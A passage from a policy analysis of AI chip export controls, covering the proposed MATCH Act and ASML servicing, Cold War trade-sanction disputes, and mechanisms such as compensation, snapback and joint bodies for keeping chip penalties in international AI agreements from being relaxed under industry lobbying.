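2. Within 240 days they either certify that every allied supplier has adopted equivalent controls or give Congress a list of those that have not. They can extend the deadline once, by up to 60 days.
3. The Commerce Department imposes American controls on machines from the listed countries, for example by restricting the American components inside them.
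4. If an ally then adopts the controls, Commerce may drop the American ones. If the ally later weakens its rules, Commerce has to bring them back within 60 days.

The third step relies on the foreign direct product rule, under which the United States claims authority over goods that foreign companies make with American technology. The text would extend the rule to foreign machines with any amount of controlled American content. The Senate version sets a 150-day deadline that could be extended by 90 days, so the allies would have at most 240 days, compared with 300 under the House text.

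In the earlier example, X relaxed the penalty because its firms lost more than X gained in security. Under the act, X could not make that choice. The fourth step would also reassure Y and Z, because X could not regain its sales by adopting controls and then enforcing them weakly.

The arrangement is lopsided, though, because it would write American limits on equipment into law but would not stop the United States from selling China the finished chips that allied machines help to make. The equipment limits should reassure allies for the five years before the act expired. But IO+ reports complaints in the Netherlands that Nvidia kept selling to China, with a quarter of the proceeds going to the US government, while Washington demanded sacrifices from ASML. American officials could reply that buying chips keeps a country dependent, whereas buying machines does not. A Dutch minister may find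 it hard to defend ASML's losses at home with that argument.

In 2026 Beijing also adopted decrees that threaten heavy penalties for foreign companies that break contracts to obey another country's sanctions. ASML could therefore be punished in the United States for servicing a machine and in China for refusing.

The benefit of a servicing ban is uncertain. Some unnamed experts cited by ChinaTalk expect China's advanced machines to stop working within a year without ASML and Tokyo Electron. ChinaTalk expects less disruption, because the companies' engineers in China are mostly Chinese and could keep doing the work for someone else. Replacement parts would be harder to get, especially for lithography. Brian Mast chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, which approved the bill by 36 votes to 8. He said China can't make its own chips without the machines and parts the bill covers, and probably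 won't be able to "for years to come" (*Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances MATCH Act*, 2026). The Vanguard USA reports that Dassen accepts that the limits might slow China but says they won't stop it from building its own equipment.

Industry lobbying led lawmakers to narrow the first draft of the bill, and Eastland reports that the version for the defence bill would require American permission for servicing rather than ban it. The Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, planned to raise the matter with Trump at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, according to Mediafax's *O lege americană privind exporturile către China provoacă tensiuni cu UE*. Sjoerdsma said his European colleagues agreed that a joint response would be important if the bill became law.

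### Three Cold War cases

During the Cold War, the United States and its allies often argued over trade with the Soviet Union. In three disputes in the 1980s, companies' sales conflicted with a common policy, and the disputes had different outcomes.

President Jimmy Carter announced a grain embargo on 4 January 1980, days after Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan. He let the Soviet Union buy the 8 million tonnes a year that a 1975 agreement guaranteed but stopped the sale of another 17 million, worth more than $2 billion. The government bought cancelled contracts to support prices, but farmers still blamed the embargo when their incomes fell. The American Farm Bureau Federation, the largest farm organisation, first supported the embargo and then campaigned against it.

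Canada, Australia and the European Community had promised not to replace the American grain. Argentina refused and sold to the Soviet Union at high prices. The Soviet Union imported about 31 million tonnes of grain that year, roughly 6 million less than it had planned, so the embargo stopped about a third of the grain it was meant to stop. Some of Argentina's usual customers bought American grain instead, and total American grain exports rose. American farmers therefore lost far fewer sales than they had feared, but they noticed the lost Soviet market more than the gains elsewhere.

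During the 1980 election campaign, Ronald Reagan promised to end the grain embargo on the Soviet Union. He lifted it on 24 April 1981, after almost 16 months, while Soviet troops were still in Afghanistan. Later that year, Congress promised to compensate farmers if a president singled out their exports again.

In December 1981, after Poland's communist government declared martial law, Reagan barred American companies from supplying equipment for a pipeline that would carry Siberian gas to Western Europe. General Electric lost orders for turbine parts worth about $175 million. Caterpillar lost an order for pipelaying machines worth about $90 million to its Japanese rival Komatsu. Robert Michel, the Republican leader in the House, whose Illinois district included Caterpillar's headquarters, opposed the sanctions.

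In June 1982 Reagan extended American sanctions on equipment for the Soviet gas pipeline to the foreign subsidiaries of American companies and to foreign companies that used American designs under licence. This hit John Brown in Britain, AEG-Kanis in West Germany and Nuovo Pignone in Italy, which were building turbines for the pipeline to a General Electric design. European governments objected that the United States was interfering with contracts already signed while still selling American grain to the Soviet Union. Britain and France ordered companies to deliver, and the United States responded by cutting some of the companies off from American equipment.

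Reagan withdrew the sanctions on 13 November 1982, less than five months after extending them and while Poland was still under martial law. The allies had agreed to study their trade policy towards the Soviet bloc together, which let him present the retreat as an exchange, although France denied being part of any deal.

The **Toshiba-Kongsberg affair** was a breach of the export rules of CoCom, a committee in Paris through which the United States, most of its NATO allies and Japan agreed on lists of goods not to sell to communist countries. Any exception needed every member's agreement, but each government enforced the lists itself. In the early 1980s Toshiba Machine, a Japanese company partly owned by Toshiba, secretly sold the Soviet Union large milling machines that could shape quieter submarine propellers. Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned arms maker, supplied the computer controls.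 The sale was worth about $17 million. American officials said it would cost the West billions to detect the quieter submarines.

When the sale became public in 1987, the Senate voted to ban all of Toshiba's products from the United States, a market worth more than $2 billion a year to the company. Toshiba lobbied hard against the ban, with help from American electronics companies that used its components. The law Congress passed in 1988 banned imports only from Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's trading arm, and barred the parent companies from federal contracts. Both penalties lasted three years.

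Lobbying reduced the punishment, but the controls became stricter. Japan barred Toshiba Machine from exporting to communist countries for a year, lengthened prison sentences for violations and hired more inspectors. In January 1988 CoCom's members agreed to enforce their rules more strictly on a shorter list of goods. They began to loosen the controls in 1990, after communist governments fell in Eastern Europe, and dissolved CoCom in 1994.

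### Whether losses or disagreement did more

Losses at home and disagreement among allies often occur together, so their effects are hard to separate. It helps to treat the two stages of the pipeline sanctions as separate cases and to add the Dutch refusal to sell EUV machines to China.

| Measure | Loss to firms | Position of other suppliers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grain embargo | Feared to be large, partly recovered | Argentina refused, others helped at first | Lifted after almost 16 months |
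| Pipeline sanctions on American firms | Over $250 million in orders | Europe and Japan kept selling | Extended after 6 months |
| Pipeline sanctions on European firms | Large contracts at risk | Open defiance | Withdrawn in under 5 months |
| CoCom controls after 1987 | Small, for a few machines | Agreement on the danger | Kept until the Cold War ended |
| Dutch refusal of EUV sales to China | Possibly billions of euros | No other supplier | Still in force after 7 years |

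The pipeline case is the clearest evidence that disagreement among allies mattered more than the firms' lost sales. American companies had been losing orders for six months when Reagan tightened the sanctions in June, so their losses had not persuaded him to drop them. The main change between then and November, when he lifted the sanctions, was the fight with European governments. The congressional elections on 2 November may also have contributed to his decision, because Republicans in manufacturing states were nervous about jobs.

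The grain embargo is better evidence that losses at home weaken penalties, since Reagan had promised farmers he would lift it and did so. Argentina's sales made that promise easier to keep, because the embargo's defenders could not show that it was doing the Soviet Union much harm. But Reagan might well have lifted the embargo even if it had been working. The H20 reversal in 2025 also shows that a government can give way without disagreement among allies, since the American government did so when no ally was selling China a substitute in quantity.

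The EUV refusal suggests that a control can last despite a large loss if there is no other supplier. The test is imperfect because ASML has had more demand for EUV machines than it could easily meet, so it has probably lost much less than the Chinese orders would have been worth.

Disagreement among allies mattered more than losses at home in deciding whether a penalty worked, but those losses could end a penalty whether or not the allies agreed. The American controls on satellite exports lasted about 14 years despite European competition because Congress had written them into law, but the law couldn't stop customers from buying elsewhere.

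The MATCH Act resembles the pipeline sanctions of June 1982, because it would extend American rules to European companies over their governments' objections. The allies have more in common this time, since the Dutch already restrict some of ASML's sales and Sefcovic says that Europe shares the aim of preventing the technology's misuse. The act would also give them time to adopt their own controls before the American ones take effect, which Reagan did not do. ASML would lose the same Chinese sales either way, but the Dutch government would have less reason to help the company evade rules that the government had made itself. Martin argues that a leading country's own sacrifices win over its partners, which suggests that Washington could negotiate allied controls more easily if it stopped licensing H200s.

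## Ways to make a chip penalty hold

Proposals for AI agreements describe how members would deny chips to outsiders but barely address the sales that the members' own chipmakers would lose. Governments have tools that could make such a penalty harder to relax, and have tried several of them in other disputes.

### What the proposals say about lost sales

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes a Secure Chips Agreement. An international agency would set safety standards and check whether countries met them. Members would not export large quantities of the best chips to a country that failed the check, and they would reconsider once it complied. Only the governments of the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea would have to take an active part.

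Belfield expects these governments to keep withholding chips because they would fear unsafe AI being developed elsewhere and would not want countries with lax rules to undercut them. The main risks he lists are smuggling, resentment among the excluded countries and tension with China. He does not list lost sales, although he recalls that American drug companies lobbied in the 1990s against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention. In September 2024 he thought the US chip controls had enough support from both parties to last for the foreseeable future. Support in Congress did last, but ten months later the administration promised licences for the H20, which did not require Congress's consent.

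O'Keefe (2024), in *Chips for Peace*, proposes that the United States and its allies regulate their own AI developers, share the benefits of AI with other members and jointly restrict exports to nonmembers. These benefits, which might include cash or cheap access to AI models, are meant partly to compensate countries for the burdens of membership. Much of this help would go to poorer members, but the companies losing chip sales would be in a few rich ones. O'Keefe warns that governments may be lenient towards AI developers that are their "national champions", and the H20 reversal shows that the warning applies to chipmakers too.

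The strictest plan comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian nonprofit that wants governments to stop the development of AI far more capable than people. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a full draft treaty, which the United States and China would lead. Sales of AI chips to nonmembers would face a presumption of denial, and sales between members a presumption of approval. Members would also need authorisation to sell nonmembers any other chip made with 28-nanometre technology or better, which includes the processors in most phones and computers. Many companies besides Nvidia would therefore lose customers.

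This treaty avoids the H20 problem in one respect, because China would be a member and American companies could sell it chips under supervision. But it would cost chipmakers a lot everywhere by banning large training runs and research into faster AI chips, and by letting the governing council cap chip production. Nvidia would have much more reason to oppose the whole agreement than to oppose the penalty on outsiders. Scher and colleagues acknowledge costs to industry and financial markets, and propose compensating people who own chips, but not companies that lose future sales.

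*The Closing Window* (Barnett 2026), a newer paper from the same institute, predicts that AI companies will lobby against restraint but does not discuss chipmakers' lost exports. It argues that leaders worried enough to restrain their own AI development would probably be worried enough to enforce the rules on others. The security gain, S, would then be so large that the firms' loss, L, would hardly matter. That is plausible for a country caught building something dangerous, but less so for one that has merely declined to join, since the danger from selling it one more shipment of chips would seem small.

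In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) list export controls and production quotas among the tools for a worldwide pause, but say they do not assume that governments already have the will to use them.

If lobbying threatens a penalty, members have six main ways to protect it. They differ in who bears the cost and who can still yield to the lobbying.

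| Device | Who bears the cost | Who could still relax the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Compensating chipmakers | Taxpayers | The same government as before |
| Taxing the outsider's goods | Members' consumers and the outsider's exporters | The government that set the tariff |
| Automatic return of penalties | Members' chipmakers | All members together, or one that ignores the rule |
| Decisions by a joint body | Members' chipmakers | The body, or a member that leaves |
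| Sharing the proceeds of permitted sales | The outsider's buyers, or the chipmaker if it absorbs the charge | The members that issue licences |
| Full access for outsiders that join | The outsider, which has to comply | Whoever certifies that it has complied |

### Compensating the chipmakers

Under the earlier condition, S + B > (w × L) + O, the government that gave its firms' losses a weight (w) of 1.6 relaxed the penalty because the left side was 60 and the right side was 64. If it pays its chipmaker 10, the uncompensated loss falls from 40 to 30, which counts as 48 after weighting. Adding the payment of 10 brings the right side to 58, so the government keeps the penalty.

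Each dollar of compensation lowers the right side by w − 1, or 60 cents in this case. Compensation therefore works best when a government gives its firms' losses a lot of extra weight. It does not counter an offer from the outsider, such as resuming rare earth exports.

Members could also compensate one another. In the example of countries X, Y and Z, X lost 10 by keeping the penalty, while Y gained 10 and Z gained 20. If Y paid X 5 and Z paid X 10, X and Y would each have a net gain of 5 and Z a net gain of 10, so all three would do better than if the penalty collapsed.

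Governments have paid exporters before. After China retaliated against American tariffs in 2018, the first Trump administration paid farmers about $23 billion and kept the tariffs. President Carter bought cancelled grain contracts in 1980, but farmers still turned against his embargo.

Compensating Nvidia probably would not have prevented the H20 reversal. The government could have bought the company's unsold H20 chips, perhaps for public laboratories, which would have removed Nvidia's incentive to sell chips it had already written off. But Nvidia's shareholders seemed to value the Chinese market at far more than those chips, and Congress would have had to approve money for a very profitable company.

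It could also become expensive, because an outsider could enlarge the bill on purpose by placing orders just before the members cut it off.

### Taxing the outsider's goods

A tariff, the penalty in Nordhaus's climate club, creates supporters in the industries it protects. For this reason, American tariffs on Chinese goods have been somewhat durable. The Trump administration imposed them in 2018, and President Biden kept them and raised the rate on Chinese electric cars to 100% in 2024. By contrast, the H20 restriction lasted three months before the government promised licences.

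Retaliation can still lead a government to cut its tariffs. In April 2025 the United States raised its new tariffs on Chinese goods to 145%, then cut them to 30% in May after China restricted rare earth exports. The H20 restriction was meant to keep the chips out of China. Nvidia would have had little reason to fight a tariff, but a tariff would not have stopped Chinese companies from buying the H20.

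A treaty could use a tariff to supplement or replace a chip penalty. The tariff would put pressure on an outsider that exports a lot of manufactured goods to members, but not on one that exports little to them. Many countries would also need to change their trade commitments, because World Trade Organization (WTO) rules generally require a country to charge all WTO members the same tariff rates.

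### Penalties that return automatically

Most international penalties need a new decision, which gives anyone who opposes them a chance to block it. The nuclear deal with Iran reversed this. Under a 2015 UN Security Council resolution, any government taking part in the deal could notify the Council that Iran had seriously broken it. The UN's earlier sanctions would then return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Any of the five permanent members could block that measure, so Russia and China could not use their vetoes to stop the sanctions from returning.

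Britain, France and Germany sent the notice on 28 August 2025. A resolution to keep the sanctions lifted and a Russian and Chinese proposal to wait another six months each won four of the Council's 15 votes. The sanctions returned in late September. Russia and China called this invalid and said they would not be bound by it. The automatic return, known as snapback, determined whether the sanctions were legally in force, but governments still had to enforce them.

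A chip agreement could use the same rule. Suppose five countries supply chips and each independently has a 30% chance, in any year, of wanting to relax a penalty. If any one country can undo the penalty by selling, the chance that it ends that year is about 83%. If the penalty continues unless all five agree to end it, the chance is about one in 400. Members influence each other and sometimes ignore rules, so the real difference would be smaller.

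Snapback would have changed the H20 outcome only if it had been part of American law. If Congress had passed a law that restored the licence ban unless Congress voted otherwise, the president could not have settled the matter with Nvidia in July. An international rule alone would have depended on the same administration that wanted to issue the licences. The MATCH Act would similarly restore American controls when an ally weakens its own, but it would bind the allies' toolmakers and not affect American chip licences.

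The Iranian model also works better for a country that has accepted limits in return for relief, as Iran had, because members can withdraw the relief. An outsider that has never joined has received no relief, so members have to keep their original penalty going instead.

### Decisions by a joint body

Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, a technical agency would authorise and track every sale of AI chips. A council of the United States and China, which could later add members, would oversee the agency. The council could amend the treaty only if both governments agreed, a rule meant to make it "resilient to short-term pressures". A company that wanted to sell to an outsider could no longer succeed by persuading only one president.

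A chipmaker could still ask its government to leave the treaty, but leaving requires 12 months' notice, and the departing country would have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters and its advanced chipmaking equipment. Few governments would give up their data centres to win one export market, so the cost of backing down (B) would be very large. The two-member council is the weaker point, because if American and Chinese chipmakers both wanted to sell to the same outsider, the two governments might easily agree to let them.

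CoCom's unanimity rule had a similar weakness during the Cold War. Members often granted one another exceptions, and a government that wanted its own had a reason to approve the others'. In the late 1970s the United States asked for more exceptions than any other member.

O'Keefe also expects allied governments to want a formal system as their export controls become more important, with procedures that keep the more powerful members from acting alone. If the Netherlands and Japan had been able to vote on H20 licences in July 2025, they would have had good reason to object, because they had been restricting their own toolmakers at Washington's request. Huang would have had to win over several governments, some with no interest in Nvidia's profits. A joint body probably would have stopped or delayed the H20 reversal. But the administration would first have had to give other countries a veto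 over an American company's sales, and has shown no sign of wanting to.

### Sharing the money from permitted sales

The 15% revenue share on the H20 gave one government money for relaxing its own control. An agreement could instead require members to pool any charge on sales to outsiders. In the earlier example, a government that weighed its firms' losses at 48 gave in when offered 15, because the total of 63 was more than 60. If it had to split the 15 equally among five members, it would receive 3. The total would then be 51, which is below 60, so it would keep the penalty.

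Pooling the money removes the advantage of a separate deal, but it gives every member a reason to approve more sales. Members could reduce that incentive by paying the money into a fund for countries that join, so that no member's treasury gains from a licence. The United States would face the same constitutional objection to taxing exports that critics raised against the 15% payment.

Sharing would hardly have affected the H20, because the government promised the licences several weeks before the 15% payment became public.

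### A clear way in

A chipmaker shut out of a foreign market wants access and may not care how it gets in. If ending the penalty is the only way, it will lobby for that. Under Belfield's agreement and the draft treaty, it could also sell to the country once the country joined and complied. Its lobbyists could therefore press the country to join, and its profits would grow as more countries did.

A policy of this kind already has supporters in Washington. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, favoured sorting countries into tiers and using chips "as leverage to cut smart deals" with countries not firmly aligned with either the United States or its rivals. It also warned that too much control would cut American firms off from large foreign markets.

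The chipmaker may lobby members to admit an outsider that has not really complied. A government under that pressure could certify the country as compliant and present this as enforcement. An independent agency, like the one Belfield proposes, would be harder to persuade.

A country could also join, buy chips and then leave. Scher and colleagues therefore treat chipmaking equipment more strictly than chips, because chips wear out or become outdated in a few years, while a factory can produce new ones for many years. They also mention chips that stop working unless several governments keep renewing a licence. Such chips would strengthen the penalty, but Beijing has already questioned Nvidia about hidden shutdown features, so it might refuse to buy them.

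Giving China a path to chip access would not have kept the H20 restriction in place in 2025, because the American government wanted to hold China back and offered no terms on which it would stop.

### The Montreal Protocol

The best example of a trade penalty that worked is in the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty to protect the ozone layer. It limited chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. Members had to ban CFC imports from nonmembers within a year of the treaty taking effect in 1989. From 1993 they also banned CFC exports to nonmembers and, after agreeing on a list, imports from them of products containing CFCs, such as refrigerators and car air conditioners. A nonmember could avoid these bans by showing that it met the treaty's limits.

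Every UN member state had joined the Montreal Protocol by 2009, and the members hardly had to use the trade penalty. The economist Scott Barrett explains why governments believed the threat in his 2003 book *Environment and Statecraft*. If members cut production and kept trading freely, factories outside the treaty could make the banned chemicals and sell them to members' customers. The members would lose business and some of the benefit to the ozone layer. Restricting trade protected them from both losses, so they would want to do it even if the threat failed to make an outsider join.

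The protocol also took effect only once at least 11 countries, together accounting for two-thirds of world consumption, had joined. A government that joined therefore knew that the rules would cover most of the market. As more countries joined, staying out meant losing more trade, so the remaining countries had more reason to join.

The gains were large enough that the United States might have acted alone. Barrett cites estimates by the US Environmental Protection Agency that cutting CFCs would cost the country about $21 billion and bring Americans about $1.4 trillion in benefits, even if no other country took part. Because S was so large, officials did not need to worry much about the exact size of L. American manufacturers also had less to lose than they first feared. CFCs brought DuPont, the largest producer, only about 2% of its revenue, and it was developing substitutes that it could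 sell once CFCs were gone.

The penalty did not persuade China and India to join at first. They argued that rich countries had caused the problem and should help pay for the solution. In 1990 the members set up a fund of $160 million to help developing countries switch, and promised to raise it to $240 million if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

### How chips differ from CFCs

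Chips are easier to withhold than CFCs. Companies in more than a dozen countries made CFCs, while a handful of companies control the main steps in making the best AI chips. Five governments could deny an outsider those chips without waiting for countries that make up two-thirds of the world market to sign a treaty.

But the chipmakers have more at stake. China alone brought in 13% of Nvidia's revenue in the year before the H20 restriction, while worldwide CFC sales brought in 2% of DuPont's. DuPont could also replace its lost sales with substitutes that the treaty made necessary. A chip penalty creates no such market for Nvidia, although Nvidia can sell standard chips to other buyers while those chips are scarce.

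Another difference is that much of the Montreal penalty kept foreign goods out, which helped members' own companies, whereas refusing to export chips hurts them. China could already make its own CFCs in 1990, but that did not protect its refrigerator factories from losing customers abroad. If China learned to make enough of its own AI chips, however, a chip penalty would hardly affect it. O'Keefe accepts that this would seriously weaken his plan unless China were a member.

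A closer copy of the protocol would restrict imports of AI services from outsiders as well as exports of chips to them. American AI companies would support it because it would shield them from Chinese competitors, and it would still hurt an outsider that made its own chips. Enforcing it might be hard. The Montreal members considered banning imports of goods that were made with CFCs but didn't contain them. In 1993 they decided that this was not feasible, partly because customs officers could not identify the goods. People can also download free AI models without going through customs.

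Members of an AI agreement would also have no estimate comparable to the agency's $1.4 trillion in benefits. Governments disagree about how dangerous advanced AI is, and a chipmaker can use the uncertainty to argue that one more sale would do no harm.

### The case against binding too tightly

A penalty helps recruit members only if outsiders believe both that it will be imposed if they stay out and that it will be lifted if they join. Suppose an outsider would lose 60 by joining, and staying out carries a 90% chance of a penalty that would do it 100 in harm. If it is sure that the members will sell it chips once it joins, it joins, because a loss of 60 is better than an expected loss of 90. If it thinks there is a 40% chance that the penalty will stay in place anyway, its expected loss from joining rises to 100, so it stays out.

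A law can stay in force after the reason for it has gone. The Jackson-Vanik amendment of 1974 made normal trade terms with the Soviet Union depend on whether it let its citizens emigrate. Russia allowed this in the early 1990s, but Congress did not remove the amendment for Russia until 2012. The amendment did little economic damage, because presidents could grant normal terms year by year, but Russian officials resented it and had reason to doubt that Washington would honour its side of such bargains.

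Tight rules can also keep governments from signing. Two-thirds of the US Senate would have to approve a treaty, and a government that expects its interests to change may prefer no agreement to one it can't adjust. The political scientists Peter Rosendorff and Helen Milner argued in 2001 that trade agreements are easier to reach, and last longer, if members can temporarily suspend their obligations at some cost. Otherwise a government under heavy pressure at home has to break the agreement or leave it.

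A chip agreement could copy this by letting a member pay the others for permission to resume sales for a limited period. But one member's temporary sales could undo the restraint of all the others, and the outsider would keep the chips after the period ended. Barnett rates the spread of hardware that governments cannot track as difficult to reverse, but weak enforcement as reversible. A member that wrongly withholds a chip can sell it next year, but it can't easily recover one it should not have sold. That favours erring towards tight rules, at least for the most powerful chips.

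The members could make the penalty hard to lift unless the outsider complies, and automatic to lift once it does. The treaty would state what an outsider has to do, inspectors would certify that it had done so, and chip sales would resume by a fixed date unless all the members objected. The outsider could then get chips sooner by joining than by waiting for chipmakers to lobby against the penalty. It would still have to trust the inspectors, and Beijing is unlikely to do that unless it helps to choose them.
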